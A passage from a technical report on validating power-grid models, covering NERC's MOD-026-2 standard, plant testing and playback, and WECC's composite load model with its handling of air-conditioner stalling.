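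Under R5 the planner has 90 days to accept the submission or refuse it with an explanation. If the planner refuses, R6 gives the owner 90 days to send a better model or a technical justification for keeping the old one. The planner can reopen the matter if it finds a deficiency in a model already in use, and the owner then has 180 days to respond. The seven requirements do not provide for a third party to settle the dispute if the owner defends its model and the planner still does not believe it.

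Conversely, under R7 an owner can ask for the model of its plant that the planner is using, and the planner must provide it within 90 days. That should help the many owners who lack their own model data, and it gives them a chance to notice if the planner's copy is out of date.

Whether a model passes can depend on local rules. *MOD-026-2 Updates* (Perez, 2026), a set of slides by a compliance engineer at Texas RE, describes tests by ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. In one test, ERCOT runs the model with no disturbance, and a sound model should hold steady. A run of 3 to 5 seconds was enough for older grids, but ERCOT now runs the simulation for 20 seconds because slow interactions between the controls of inverter-based plants, or in large electronic loads such as data centres, may not show in the first few seconds. It rejects any model that drifts. A model that starts to drift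 only after ten seconds could therefore pass in an area with a shorter test and fail in Texas.

The new standard, MOD-026-2, only partly provides the uniformity that FERC asked for in Order 901. Every owner has to submit the same kinds of model and evidence, but the test of whether the evidence is good enough can vary from one planner's area to the next. There is a case for this, since a planner in a weak part of the grid may need detail that planners elsewhere do not. But it also means that a model's acceptance under MOD-026-2 does not imply any particular degree of accuracy. FERC nevertheless found that the standard answered its directives.

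### The dispute over older plants

The requirement for EMT models has an exception for legacy facilities, and this exception drew the only objection that FERC had to rule on. The standard defines legacy facilities as plants that began commercial operation before MOD-026-2 took effect. Their owners must supply an EMT model only if the planner asks for one, and Perez notes that the planner must now attach a statement of need. Even then, an owner is exempt if the original manufacturer no longer supports an EMT model for the plant. The draft treats a company that has bought or absorbed the manufacturer as the manufacturer, so a change of name alone does not exempt the owner.

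Six grid operators, including ERCOT, PJM and the operators in New England and New York, supported the standard but asked FERC to remove the exemption for unsupported plants. They argued that it moved the burden of obtaining a model from the owner, who has access to the plant, to the planner, who does not. Without those models, they said, planners could not accurately assess a grid with many inverters, because positive-sequence studies alone are inadequate there. They also feared that excusing owners once support ends would give manufacturers less reason to maintain their models for the life of a plant, and owners less leverage to insist on it. They were also concerned that the definition of a legacy facility included plants still in the process of connecting to the grid.

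NERC replied that an owner without the manufacturer's help would have to work out the plant's behaviour through extensive testing. Learning how the plant responds to large disturbances would require deliberately stressing it, which would be expensive and could endanger the grid. A planner could instead use a generic EMT model with parameters borrowed from similar plants. NERC also said the exemption would not weaken manufacturers' incentives, because it applies only where their support has already ended. NERC expected the number of exempt plants to shrink as new plants arrived with models.

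FERC sided with NERC. It was not persuaded that the operators had shown a significant reliability risk, and it gave weight to NERC's judgement as the body responsible for the standards. Owners who claim the exemption must document that the manufacturer's support has ended. FERC added that the standard does not override the rules for connecting new plants, so a developer must still provide a validated EMT model if the transmission provider performs an EMT study of the connection.

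NERC's point about testing is hard to dispute, since nobody wants engineers to create severe faults near an ageing solar plant just to see whether it trips. But its substitute, a generic model with a neighbouring plant's parameters, is much weaker. It can show roughly how that type of plant behaves, but not the settings at which this particular plant disconnects. The planner still receives a positive-sequence model under R2, with documentation for its settings, but such a model cannot faithfully represent some of the fastest trips.

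The problem may also not shrink as predicted. New plants reduce the exempt share of the fleet, but the number of exempt plants can still grow for years as manufacturers drop old products or go out of business. The arguments that FERC summarizes don't include the number of plants affected, so it is difficult to tell how much the exemption matters.

### The wait until 2029

MOD-026-2 took effect on April 1, 2026, but most of its duties start later. Perez dates R1 and R7 to April 1, 2027, and R2 to R6 to April 1, 2029. IESO's *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026* (2026) lists the same dates for Ontario. Under NERC's draft implementation plan, planners get a year to write their requirements and owners then get two years to meet them, which leaves nine months before FERC's deadline of January 1, 2030 for everything in Order 901. The draft had also put R7 in 2029. The earlier date lets owners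 see the models in use two years before they have to submit new ones.

The ten-year cycle carries over from the old standards, so an owner who last submitted a model in 2022 has until the end of 2032. But the old standards ended when the new one took effect, which leaves a gap of three years. If an owner last tested a generator in September 2016, the next check would have been due in September 2026, but under MOD-026-2 it can wait until April 2029, when the evidence will be more than twelve years old. The gap also affects changes to a plant. If an owner alters a unit's dynamic response in November 2026, Perez says the updated model is due by April 1, 2029, which is 29 months after the change instead of 180 days.

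Local rules can close much of this gap. ERCOT has its own requirements for updating models, and Perez warns that the new dates do not postpone earlier regional deadlines. Texas RE strongly recommends that owners submit early, but planners need not review a submission until they have set their requirements, and may later find it unacceptable. If owners missed a deadline under the old standards, Texas RE will most likely open only an internal report, ask them to keep their records, and look for a plan to be ready by 2029.

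Rules on how planners should use the new EMT models are further behind. A separate NERC project would add EMT modelling to the standards for connection studies and planning data, but Henry reported in August 2026 that it was on hold.

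## Testing the model of a single power plant

An owner who has to show that a plant's model matches its measured response can run a staged test, deliberately disturbing the plant and recording what it does. In the alternative, called playback, the owner waits for a real disturbance on the grid, feeds the recorded voltage and frequency into the model, and checks whether the simulated plant puts out the same power as the real one.

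### Staged tests

The WSCC's successor is the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, or WECC. In its testing guideline, WECC (2020) asks for a series of tests on a conventional generator, each of which isolates a few of the model's parameters:

1. **Saturation.** With the generator disconnected from the grid, engineers raise the field current until the voltage reaches at least 105 percent of its rated value. The curve bends as the iron core saturates.
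2. **Inertia.** They run the generator at moderate power, open its circuit breaker and record how fast the rotor speeds up.
3. **Reactances and time constants.** They open the breaker again, this time while the generator produces almost no real power but absorbs a lot of reactive power, and record how voltage and field current settle.
4. **Excitation system.** They change the voltage reference, the value that the regulator tries to hold, typically by 2 percent, and record the generator's voltage and field voltage.
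5. **Governor.** On a hydroelectric unit, they change the speed reference and record the position of the water gates and the power.

The inertia test calculates a machine's inertia from a recording of its speed after the breaker opens. Inertia is expressed as H, the energy stored in the spinning rotor divided by the machine's rating, in seconds. When the breaker opens, all the turbine's power goes into accelerating the rotor, so speed at first rises at a rate of P/(2H), where P is the power before the trip as a fraction of the rating. A machine with an H of 4 seconds, running at a tenth of its rating, would gain 1.25 percent in speed each second, or 0.75 hertz per second. If the recording shows a rise of 1 hertz per second, H is 3 seconds, not 4.

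After each test, the engineer applies the same step or trip to the model and compares the simulated and measured curves. WECC's guideline mentions their general shape, rise time, overshoot, delays, and initial and final values.

Staged tests can be expensive. A plant taken off line for testing earns nothing but still burns fuel, and maintenance schedules or emission limits can restrict what engineers may try, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues, 2014). Safety also limits what they can test. NERC's *Power Plant Model Verification and Testing for Synchronous Machines* (2018) puts the protection of staff and equipment first and gives plant operators the final judgement on what is safe.

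The results also depend on who tests the plant. The North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI) is a group of utilities, researchers and government agencies that promotes the use of PMUs. In NASPI's *Model Validation Technical Workshop* (2013), Bonneville's engineers described a plant that two consultants had tested separately. The consultants' models predicted different responses, and nobody could tell from the test reports which was right. A PMU recording of a real disturbance then showed that both were wrong.

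### Playing a disturbance back

Yang and Kosterev (2009), in *Performance Monitoring and Model Validation of Power Plants*, describe how Bonneville does playback. The second engineer is the Dmitry Kosterev who had helped replay the August 1996 blackout. That replay required a model of the whole western grid, but playback needs only the plant:

1. The engineers copy the plant, its transformers and its dynamic model out of the regional base case, and put a controllable source in place of the rest of the grid.
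2. They use the control centre's telemetry to set which units were running and how much each was producing.
3. They solve a power flow so that the simulation starts from the recorded conditions.
4. They make the source follow the recorded voltage and frequency while the model computes the plant's real and reactive power.
5. They plot the computed power over the recorded power.

The recorded voltage and frequency already reflect the disturbance's effects on the plant, so the engineers do not need to know what caused it, but they do need to know how the plant was operating. One of Bonneville's input files, shown at the NASPI workshop, covers a plant with two gas turbines producing 165.0 and 155.7 megawatts and a steam turbine producing 236.2. A letter beside each unit marks it as "baseloaded", meaning that it does not respond to frequency, and a good model will appear to fail if that letter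 is wrong.

WECC's guideline requires a record at least 30 seconds long, with at least 20 samples a second. Testing the excitation model requires an event that suddenly changes voltage by more than 2 percent, or changes reactive power by more than 10 percent of the machine's rating. Testing the governor model requires a frequency change of more than 0.05 hertz. Silverstein and colleagues count 10 to 15 usable disturbances a year in the western grid.

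Bonneville can also create its own disturbances. Its Chief Joseph substation has a 1,400-megawatt braking resistor, made of about five kilometres of steel wire per phase strung on a modified transmission tower. Switching it on for half a second makes generators across the region swing, which tests every plant with a recorder at once.

Playback costs much less than a staged test because the plant keeps running. Bonneville estimated that avoiding a test outage at the 1,100-megawatt Columbia nuclear plant preserved between $100,000 and $700,000 in revenue. But planners could not all adopt playback at the same time, because General Electric's simulation program had offered it since 2001 and Siemens's program added it only in 2015 (Kosterev, *Power Plant Model Validation*, 2015).

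Playback cannot show whether the plant and the grid would be stable together. On the real grid, a plant's reactive power changes the local voltage, and the plant then responds to the changed voltage. In playback, the source holds the voltage to the recording whatever the simulated plant does, so this feedback is missing.

### Reading the plot

Different errors show up differently in the two curves. Bonneville's engineers have named most of the errors below as common causes of a mismatch, and how each error affects the curves follows from what the equipment does.

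| Error in the model | Typical mark on the plot |
|---|---|
| Voltage regulator gain too low | Simulated reactive power moves at the right time but not far enough |
| Missing excitation limiter | Recorded reactive power levels off while simulated reactive power keeps going |
| Governor active in the model but not at the plant | After a frequency dip, simulated real power rises while recorded power stays flat |
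| Wrong control mode: the plant returns to a fixed output, but the model does not | Both curves rise, then only the recorded one sinks back |
| Power system stabilizer on in the model but off at the plant | Recorded power swings last longer than simulated ones |
| Wrong inertia | The first swings of real power have the wrong size or timing |
| Wrong transformer data | Simulated reactive power may be off before the disturbance begins |

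An engineer can test a suspicion by changing one thing in the model and running it again. Yang and Kosterev simulated a gas-fired plant's response on March 24, 2009, when Alberta separated from the western grid, first with the governor on and then with it off. They also repeated the simulation of a braking-resistor test for a generating unit at Grand Coulee dam, with the stabilizer switched off in the model.

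Some mismatches have causes outside the model. An operator may have been ramping the plant up when the disturbance began, or automatic generation control may have been changing its output. For such reasons, Yang (2016) says in *BPA PPMV Success Story* that a model very rarely matches every event well. He recommends checking several events before concluding that the model is wrong.

A mismatch can also mean that the model is right and the plant is broken. Kosterev (2010), in *Performance Monitoring and Model Validation of Power Plants Leveraging Synchrophasors*, advises planners to ask first whether a controller has failed, and to have it repaired before anyone changes the model. At the NASPI workshop, Bernard Lesieutre of the University of Wisconsin presented recordings of eight events at one plant over 14 months. The model fitted the first three events well but the rest poorly. When he set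 the stabilizer's gain to zero in the model, it fitted the later events well, which suggests that the stabilizer had stopped working between the third and fourth events.

Ordinary checks can miss such a failure. *History of the Synchrophasor Technology at BPA*, a book chapter on Bonneville's use of PMUs, describes a large plant that swung much more than expected after a braking-resistor test, even though the stabilizer's status light showed normal operation. Staff opened the controls and found an internal fault. At a large hydroelectric plant, engineers expected the governors to add about 30 megawatts after a drop in frequency, but the plant-wide controller cancelled the increase and then reduced output by about 30 megawatts.

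If an engineer had adjusted the models to fit these recordings, the faults would have become part of the models. But until someone repairs the plant, planners who use the unadjusted models are counting on a response that the plant does not give.

### How many models failed

Bonneville has the longest record of checking plants in this way. It first corrected a model using PMU data in 2001, for the dam at The Dalles, and by 2016 it had recorders at 14 conventional plants with 133 generators, according to Yang. When it began annual checks in 2011, about 60 percent of the models were deficient, according to the book chapter. At the NASPI workshop, the agency's engineers said that most models had failed to reproduce real disturbances even after staged baseline tests.

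Bonneville's engineers gave percentages, without saying how many models passed and failed or whether they were counting plants or generators. Based on the 2016 coverage, 60 percent would be about eight plants or about 80 generators. Silverstein and colleagues describe Bonneville's software as automating most of the work, but an engineer still judges the curves by eye, and a stricter engineer would presumably fail more models. The 60 percent figure is good evidence that staged tests alone were not enough in the Northwest, but weaker evidence about other regions, especially those with fewer large dams.

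Most of the errors were in stabilizers, governors, the operating mode of turbine controls, and inertia. Bonneville found that plants with modern digital controls usually had good models that stayed accurate, while those with older analogue controls had the most errors and tended to drift. The chapter reports that continued checking has "materially improved" the models, but gives no later figure to compare with the 60%.

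### The steam plants that did not respond

The most important correction came from comparing many plants at once. Simulations that blocked the governors of all large steam turbines had reproduced the frequency dip of August 10, 1996, but planners needed to know which plants would respond to the next disturbance.

Pereira, Undrill and colleagues (2003), in *A new thermal governor modeling approach in the WECC*, examined recordings of large generator trips in the western grid and found that governors added only about 40 percent as much power as they did in simulations. Frequency therefore fell further than planners expected. The shortfall also affected flows on the interties, because distant dams had to supply more of the replacement power.

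The recordings showed three kinds of plant. The first kind raised their output when frequency fell and kept it up. Baseloaded plants did not respond. The third kind responded at first, but within a minute or two a slower controller returned them to their scheduled output. Planners had been using a conventional governor model for all three, but it describes only the first kind.

Pereira and colleagues modelled the unresponsive thermal plants either as baseloaded or as having a load controller, the device that restores scheduled output. They built a database for the whole region from disturbance recordings and staged tests, then checked the new models against three system-wide tests and several large disturbances. Simulations of frequency response, intertie flows and oscillations improved. This database was only a starting point, so *New thermal governor model selection and validation in the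 WECC* (Pereira, Kosterev and colleagues, 2004) describes a procedure for obtaining validated data for the new models. By 2005, western utilities were using the approach in all their operating and planning studies, according to *New thermal governor model development* (Pereira, 2005).

Texas had a similar gap. Its grid operator required every unit to have a droop of 5 percent, and its simulation data used that figure for every unit. Droop is the percentage change in frequency that would move a generator across its full range of output, so a higher figure means a weaker response. After a real event, ERCOT (2005) calculated that the system's actual droop was 21.4 percent, so generators gave less than a quarter of the modelled response. Many units of all fuel types had not responded at all.

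The western correction had to be kept up to date. When Arizona lost 1,700 megawatts of generation in July 2012, the region's models again failed to predict frequency closely until engineers revised the governor data, according to Silverstein and colleagues' 2014 paper. A plant's response depends on how its operators choose to run it, and they can change that without telling the people who maintain the model.

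### What a small frequency dip can test

Suppose a 500-megawatt unit has a droop of 5 percent and a deadband of 0.036 hertz, which means that its governor ignores smaller deviations. Frequency dips by 0.08 hertz, the minimum that counts as evidence in the western grid under the draft of MOD-026-2. On a 60-hertz system, 5 percent is 3 hertz, so a 3-hertz change beyond the deadband would move the unit across its full 500 megawatts. The expected increase is:

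ΔP = 500 × (0.08 − 0.036) / 3 ≈ 7.3 megawatts

This is about 1.5 percent of the unit's range. Some governors return to the full droop line as soon as frequency leaves the deadband, and a unit with one would add 500 × 0.08 / 3, or about 13 megawatts. A clean recording of even a small dip could show which kind of governor the plant has and whether it is active at all, since a baseloaded unit would add nothing. The main error in the western database was about whether governors were active.

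A recorder that met WECC's guideline could miss the same unit's whole response to the smallest events the guideline accepts. These are deviations just above 0.05 hertz, at which the unit would add only about 2.3 megawatts. The guideline allows recordings of steam and gas units with a resolution of 0.5 percent, which is 2.5 megawatts if it refers to the unit's rating.

Planners care most about much larger dips. In the western grid, relays start disconnecting customers at 59.5 hertz, and the grid should be able to lose two Palo Verde units, or 2,740 megawatts, without the frequency falling that far, according to the Western Interstate Energy Board (2016). At 59.5 hertz the example unit should be adding about 77 megawatts, more than ten times its response in the test. Whether it can do so depends on things the small dip didn't test, such as how much steam the boiler can supply and how much further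 the valves can open. If the unit was already producing 480 megawatts, it could add only 20 more, yet it could still have passed the 7-megawatt test.

A staged test can move a unit further. NERC's guideline suggests testing the governor of a baseload unit at 80 to 90 percent of the unit's usual output, so that output has room to rise. The extra room makes the test more informative about the governor, but the plant normally runs with less.

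### Severe faults and limits that nothing reaches

Engineers depend on natural events to test a model against severe faults, and recorders seldom catch one. At the NASPI workshop, Robert Zavadil of the consulting firm EnerNex described searching through many PMU recordings from wind plants in Oklahoma. He needed large disturbances, but many of the recordings contained only slight changes in voltage. He found one he could use and got a "reasonable" match, but thought it might be more of a supporting data point than a validation.

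Limiters and protective relays are similarly hard to check, because engineers cannot use a recording to verify a threshold that the disturbance did not reach. NERC (2016) warned engineers that "a matching response does not mean a verified model". In its guideline, WECC asks owners to make a reasonable effort to verify reactive limits and protection settings in some other way, which usually means checking the plant's documents.

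Engineers can test some limiters directly, and NERC's guideline describes how, though it classes these tests as specialised. They often lower the limiter's threshold temporarily so that a modest voltage change reaches it. The test shows whether the limiter works and how quickly it acts, but not whether staff restored the right threshold afterwards or whether another device would trip the generator first.

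The missing behaviour matters in real disturbances. Robert Cummings of NERC told the NASPI workshop about a review of 133 disturbances. Turbine controls had acted unexpectedly 35 times, and 13 generators had tripped because equipment inside the plant, such as the power supply to pumps and fans, was sensitive to low voltage. A 2 percent voltage step would probably have revealed few of these problems.

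Inverter-based plants are a partial exception because single inverters can be tested in a laboratory. A part of WECC's guideline that did not yet have the consensus of its renewable-energy task force calls for a test in which voltage at the inverter falls to 60 percent or less. One inverter can represent all the others of its type. The plant controller that coordinates the inverters still has to be tested at the site, where engineers can disturb it only as much as the plant and the surrounding grid allow.

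## Modelling load when air conditioners stall

A plant's owner can run a staged test on a generator, but nobody can test a city's demand that way. The load at one substation consists of thousands of appliances owned by customers, and the mix in use changes with the hour and the weather. *Development and Implementation of Composite Load Model in WECC* (Kosterev, Wen and colleagues, 2015) reports that load has historically been the least accurate part of grid models, partly because of this complexity and partly because early computers could not handle a detailed load model.

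### From simple formulas to motors

Planners long represented each substation's load with a formula in which power depends only on the voltage at that moment. A constant-impedance load, such as an electric heater, draws power in proportion to the square of voltage. At 90 percent of normal voltage, it draws 81 percent of its normal power, which gives some relief to a grid that is short of voltage. A constant-current load would draw 90 percent. Constant-power loads, which include many electronic devices, still draw 100 percent because they take more current to make up for the lower voltage, so they give the grid no relief.

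The "ZIP" model mixes the three:

P = P₀ [a(V/V₀)² + b(V/V₀) + c]

Here P₀ and V₀ are the normal power and voltage, and the shares a, b and c add up to 1. EPRI wrote a program that estimated the shares from the types of customer at a substation, but most of the industry kept treating all real power as constant current and all reactive power as constant impedance.

A formula of this kind doesn't account for earlier voltage, so if voltage dips and then returns to normal, the simulated load returns to normal at the same instant. A real motor slows down while voltage is low, then draws extra current to regain speed or fails to regain it at all. In 1993 IEEE, the engineers' professional body, recommended models that include this behaviour, but few planners adopted them.

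Engineers replaying the 1996 blackouts had to add motors to match the recordings, which strengthened the case for including motors in load models. On August 4, 2000, power again swung between distant parts of the western grid, and the swings only just died away. In early 2002 western planners adopted an interim model in which induction motors made up 20 percent of the load in every season. It reproduced the north-south oscillations well enough, according to EPRI's *Technical Reference on the Composite Load Model* (2020), but it connected the motors directly to high-voltage substations, leaving out the local transformers and distribution lines. It also could not reproduce a different problem that utilities in hot regions had been recording since the 1980s.

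### How a short fault becomes a long voltage dip

After a fault, voltage normally recovers within a second. In fault-induced delayed voltage recovery (FIDVR), it stays low for much longer, even though relays have already disconnected the faulty line. The cause is usually the small single-phase motors that drive the compressors in home air conditioners:

1. A fault pulls voltage down across an area. Relays typically clear it within a few cycles.
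2. Compressor motors have so little inertia that many can stop turning in that time. Laboratory units normally stalled within three cycles, or a twentieth of a second.
3. Voltage starts to return, but most of the stalled motors do not restart. In a single-phase motor at standstill, two opposing magnetic fields of equal strength cancel each other's pull on the rotor.
4. The stalled motors draw a very large current, and their demand for reactive power holds voltage down.
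5. The motors heat up until thermal switches inside them disconnect them, some after a few seconds and others after 20 or more. Voltage then recovers, and it can overshoot because so much load has gone.

EPRI's default values give a stalled motor a resistance R and a reactance X of 0.1 each, relative to the motor's rating. Such a load draws real power of V²R/(R² + X²) and reactive power of V²X/(R² + X²). When voltage has recovered to 70 percent of normal, each equals 0.49 × 0.1 / 0.02, or 2.45 times the motor's rated power. The modelled compressor normally needs reactive power equal to about a fifth of its real power, so stalling multiplies its reactive demand by about twelve. The stalled motor's demand also rises with the square of voltage, so it grows as the grid recovers.

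Engineers at Southern California Edison, a utility serving much of the region around Los Angeles, identified the cause early. Williams, Schmus and Dawson (1992), in *Transmission voltage recovery delayed by stalled air conditioner compressors*, tested how air conditioners responded to voltage dips, built load models from the results, and used them to reproduce slow voltage recoveries on the utility's network. Utilities in Florida and around Atlanta later built similar models. All of these models were for special local studies, and planners still used the simple formulas for the interconnection as a whole.

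In 2006 and 2007 Bonneville, EPRI and Southern California Edison tested more than 25 home air conditioners in the laboratory. Every unit stalled, and most stayed stalled until their own overload protection disconnected them (Bravo, Wen and colleagues, 2009, *WECC Air Conditioner Motor Model Test Report*). The stall voltage rose with outdoor temperature, to just over 70 percent of normal in the hottest tests. Each unit has a contactor, a switch that connects the compressor to its supply and disconnects it when voltage is very low. Most contactors stayed closed until voltage fell to about 53 percent, so in a dip to 60 percent a compressor could stall and remain connected.

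Southern California Edison's *Residential Air Conditioner with VFD Test Report* (2015) gives a typical stalling voltage of 60 to 70 percent and says that recovery on the real grid has sometimes taken up to 50 seconds.

### The composite load model

WECC set up a task force in 2002 to develop a load model for studies of the whole western grid. Its composite load model places a transformer and a distribution line between the high-voltage substation and the customers, because voltage falls along the way and appliances respond to the voltage they receive. The model divides the load at the end of the line into six parts.

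| Part | What it represents | Behaviour when voltage drops |
|---|---|---|
| Motor A | Three-phase compressors in shops and offices | Slows quickly; contactors disconnect many units at very low voltage and may reconnect them |
| Motor B | Large fans | Slows gradually because of its higher inertia, and is easier to turn at lower speed |
| Motor C | Pumps | Is easier to turn at lower speed, like a fan, but has less inertia |
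| Motor D | Single-phase compressors, mostly in home air conditioners | Can stall and stay stalled |
| Electronics | Computers, televisions and electronic motor drives | Holds its power constant, then disconnects progressively |
| Static load | Heating, cooking and some lighting | Follows a ZIP formula |

Later versions can also include rooftop solar panels and other small generators.

The full model has more than 120 parameters, and planners have no practical way to measure them at each of several thousand substations. WECC therefore divides the West into 12 climate zones and labels substations as residential, commercial, mixed or rural, with separate labels for industries such as paper mills. The label "DSW_COM", for example, means a commercial substation in the Desert Southwest. A program uses the label, season and hour to estimate how much of the load belongs to each part of the model.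 Substations with the same label get the same data, even if one serves old houses and another serves new apartments.

The equations for motors A, B and C calculate how fast the motors turn. Motor D instead uses two curves fitted to the laboratory tests, one for running and one for stalled compressors. If voltage stays below a threshold, Vstall, for longer than a set time, Tstall, the simulation switches from the running curve to the stalled one. The original defaults were 60 percent and two cycles. Some of the stalled load (a fifth in EPRI's list of defaults) can restart once voltage recovers, and thermal protection gradually disconnects the rest.

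Bravo and colleagues checked Motor D against the laboratory recordings and found its behaviour very close to that of the real units. They simulated a load of 200 megawatts, or about 40,000 air conditioners, which all crossed the stalling threshold together. The laboratory tests had shown how an air conditioner behaves once it stalls, but not how many of 40,000 units, in different houses and at different points along the feeders, would stall in the same fault.

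### Why real faults stalled fewer motors

When planners added Motor D to grid studies, the simulated results were more severe than what utilities had seen in real faults. Kosterev and colleagues write that the model represented the effect of stalled air conditioners well, but that engineers could not yet predict whether air conditioners would stall or how many would.

WECC responded by adopting the composite model in two phases. In Phase 1, planners used the whole model but assumed that compressors never stalled during faults, by setting Tstall to 9999 seconds, far longer than any simulation runs. They would turn stalling on in Phase 2, once engineers had sufficiently validated the single-phase motor model against real events and agreed on how far voltage may dip and how fast it must recover.

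Even Phase 1 took several years. Davies reports in *Load Model Data Management* that volunteers at individual utilities spent two years on trial studies, which exposed errors in the data on motor protection. In August 2012 a WECC committee asked for more evaluation before it would approve the model. Every WECC base case has included the model since 2014. Bonneville found that the composite model reproduced the damping of the August 2000 oscillation better than the conventional one did, so the new model helped planners even with stalling turned off.

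Later tests at Bonneville, with the engineers John Undrill and Bernard Lesieutre, helped explain why the first laboratory results had been too pessimistic. The supply voltage is a wave that crosses zero twice in each cycle, and a motor's response to a fault depends on where in the wave the fault strikes. If the voltage collapses as the wave crosses zero, a strong electrical braking torque develops and the motor stalls very quickly. The motor has a better chance of running until relays clear the fault if the collapse comes at the crest, a quarter of a cycle (about four thousandths of a second) away from the zero crossing.

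Whether a compressor stalls also depends on how fast the voltage drops. In the laboratory, compressors tended to stall when the supply cut voltage in a single step, and were more likely to keep running when it lowered voltage over even one cycle. Recordings of real faults show the more gradual drop, because motors on the grid briefly act as generators and hold voltage up for about a cycle.

Positive-sequence models cannot show where on the voltage wave a fault strikes, and planners cannot know this in advance for a future fault. Because the three phases are a third of a cycle apart, a fault also strikes each phase at a different point on its wave, so neighbouring air conditioners on different phases may well respond differently. A single stall threshold for every compressor at a substation is therefore the wrong form of model, however accurate the threshold is. A better model would stall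 some fraction of the motors, and engineers can learn that fraction only from real events or from tests on many units under realistic conditions.

Tenza and Ghiocel (2016), in *An Analysis of the Sensitivity of WECC Grid Planning Models to Assumptions*, enabled stalling in models from four western utilities and changed one parameter at a time. Raising Vstall or shortening Tstall caused many more slow recoveries. The share of air conditioners in the load and the settings of their thermal protection also had clear effects. Tenza and Ghiocel advised utilities to focus data collection on these parameters. By 2020 the default Vstall in EPRI's list was 45 percent, well below the voltage at which the laboratory units had typically stalled.

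A model can still misrepresent how load responds to a fault when stalling is turned off. On July 29, 2009, a fault in Utah lasted for several cycles, and nearly 900 megawatts of load disconnected. Kosterev and colleagues cite the event as evidence that some voltage-sensitive equipment disconnects during a fault, so motor protection settings matter even in a study with no stalled compressors.

### One simulated fault in Idaho

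Jackson Daly, an engineer at Idaho Power, encountered the problem when simulated voltages in studies of new generators kept violating WECC's limits on voltage recovery. The utility had responded by setting Tstall to 999 seconds. Daly (2024), in *Composite Load Model Project*, called this approach flawed because stalling is a real danger to Idaho's grid. But he also found that the standard model, in which either every air conditioner at a substation stalls or none does, was far too pessimistic.

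In Daly's tests, the model switched abruptly from one outcome to the other. A Tstall of 0.1 seconds gave the same result as 999, because the fault ended before the delay ran out. Daly also tried several alternative motor models. He could make most of them resemble Idaho Power's fault records, but sometimes only with settings that contradicted the laboratory research. In one, he had to cut the thermal time constant from 10 seconds to 1 second or less. His preferred version lets some motors disconnect as voltage falls and reconnect later, which reproduced the fast recovery in the records. He had tuned that version too, and he warned that further improvement would be "guess and check" without better knowledge of how voltage varies along a feeder.

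In May 2025 Daly presented *Regional Sensitivity to Motor D Stalling*, a study of the composite model, to WECC's modelling subcommittee. He simulated a three-cycle fault on a 500-kilovolt line in Idaho at summer peak. The reactive demand of the area's load rose by about 2,200 megavars, and 1,092 megawatts of load disconnected, about a quarter of the total. Motor D accounted for roughly 925 megawatts of the disconnected load. Daly described the established remedy on his slide as "Historical Solution: Turn off Stalling".

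The size of the loss follows almost directly from the default settings. The base case Daly analysed has 1,139 megawatts of Motor D in the Idaho area, so about 81 percent of it disconnected. Under EPRI's defaults, a tenth of the motors trip early on low voltage. If all the rest stall, a fifth of them restart and thermal protection disconnects the others, for a total loss of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 percent. In the simulation, then, a fault that lasted a twentieth of a second seems to have stalled nearly every air conditioner in the area.

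Daly also found that the model contained too many air conditioners because it classed too much of Idaho's load as residential. After he got better data from local distribution planners, the residential share of peak load fell from about 60 percent to about 30. Most of Motor D is in homes, so this correction should remove much of the simulated stalling without any change to the motor model.

Other areas may have similar errors. Motor D makes up 34 percent of the load around El Paso and 6 percent in Alberta, which climate could largely explain. But one Arizona utility labels half its load as residential feeders, while Los Angeles labels none that way and 97 percent as mixed. Daly says the mix of feeder types should be fairly consistent across regions, so some of the variation probably comes from how engineers filled in the forms. He advised utilities to "Stop Disabling Stalling" and to check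 their labels.

### What western planners do now

WECC's simulations now include stalling. WECC (2026) reports that its staff used Phase 2 when they simulated disturbances on the base cases prepared in 2025. WECC's *2026 Data Preparation Manual for Interconnection-wide Cases* calls for a composite load model for each load, though it allows a default representation for loads below 5 megawatts. If nobody knows how one of these smaller loads responds, planners can still use constant current for real power and constant impedance for reactive power, the convention that the 1996 replays cast doubt on.

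WECC's staff run these simulations to find errors in the data. A utility that uses the same base case in its own study can still set Tstall to 9999, and Daly's advice suggests that some were doing so in 2025.

Stalling is now enabled in the model, but engineers are still working on the validation that was supposed to come first. WECC's *Modeling and Validation Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2025), from the meeting where Daly spoke, record members' view that accurate parameters would require a coordinated regional effort. They agreed to write a guide to the model, and their work plan included calibrating parameters, testing more equipment and checking the model against real events. A year later, WECC's *Modeling and Validation Subcommittee Meeting Agenda* (2026) still listed the plan, along with a report from Bonneville on a sixth version of the load modelling and its validation.

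The software adds a smaller uncertainty than the one about stalling. WECC is moving to a modular version of the composite model, in which engineers can replace one part, such as Motor D, without rebuilding the rest. *Modular Composite Load Model Implementation in WECC Base Case Update* (Hatton, 2026) compared the old and new versions using the same parameters, so any difference in the results came from the software. In a simulated fault in southern California, the old version disconnected up to 277 megawatts of load in the area and the new one up to 247. Nearly all of it reconnected in both cases.

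Engineers have sound reasons for leaving stalling turned off. If a model predicts voltage collapse after faults that the real grid has repeatedly survived, it is wasteful, like any pessimistic grid model, and engineers may stop believing even its correct warnings.

The argument for leaving stalling on is that stalled air conditioners have delayed recovery on real grids for decades, and a simulation with Tstall at 9999 cannot show a home air conditioner stalling. The planner would see no warning even for a desert city on the hottest afternoon of the year, when the danger is greatest. Turning stalling off also hides other mistakes. Idaho Power's oversized residential load was discovered because Daly investigated the bad result instead of suppressing it.

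It is better to leave stalling on in the model and vary the uncertain parameters, and Kosterev and colleagues encouraged such studies. The result is a range rather than a precise answer. For the Idaho fault, it runs from no stalled compressors to nearly all of them, or from zero to about 925 megawatts of lost air-conditioning load before the correction to the residential share. If the grid recovers acceptably across that range, the planner does not need to know the true figure. If it fails only near the top, the decision depends on the fraction of motors that stall, which the laboratory tests did not measure.

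That fraction will also change as people replace their air conditioners. Quint points out in *Composite Load Model Data* that some newer units drive the compressor through power electronics. WECC advises modelling motors with such drives as electronic load. Its subcommittee is now working on data centres too, where the response to a voltage dip depends on electronics and backup power systems instead of stalled motors.

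## Modelling data centres as a new kind of load

Planners had decades of recordings of stalled air conditioners before they agreed on a model of them, but they have had only a few years with large data centres. Data centres therefore show how well validation practice copes with equipment it wasn't developed for. NERC's *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference*, a draft guide for planners, reports that many sites now draw more than 100 to 500 megawatts, as much as a power station produces, and that companies have proposed campuses of 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts. Backup power equipment and its software largely determine how a site responds to a fault, and the owner chooses their settings to protect the computers.

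### How a data centre leaves the grid

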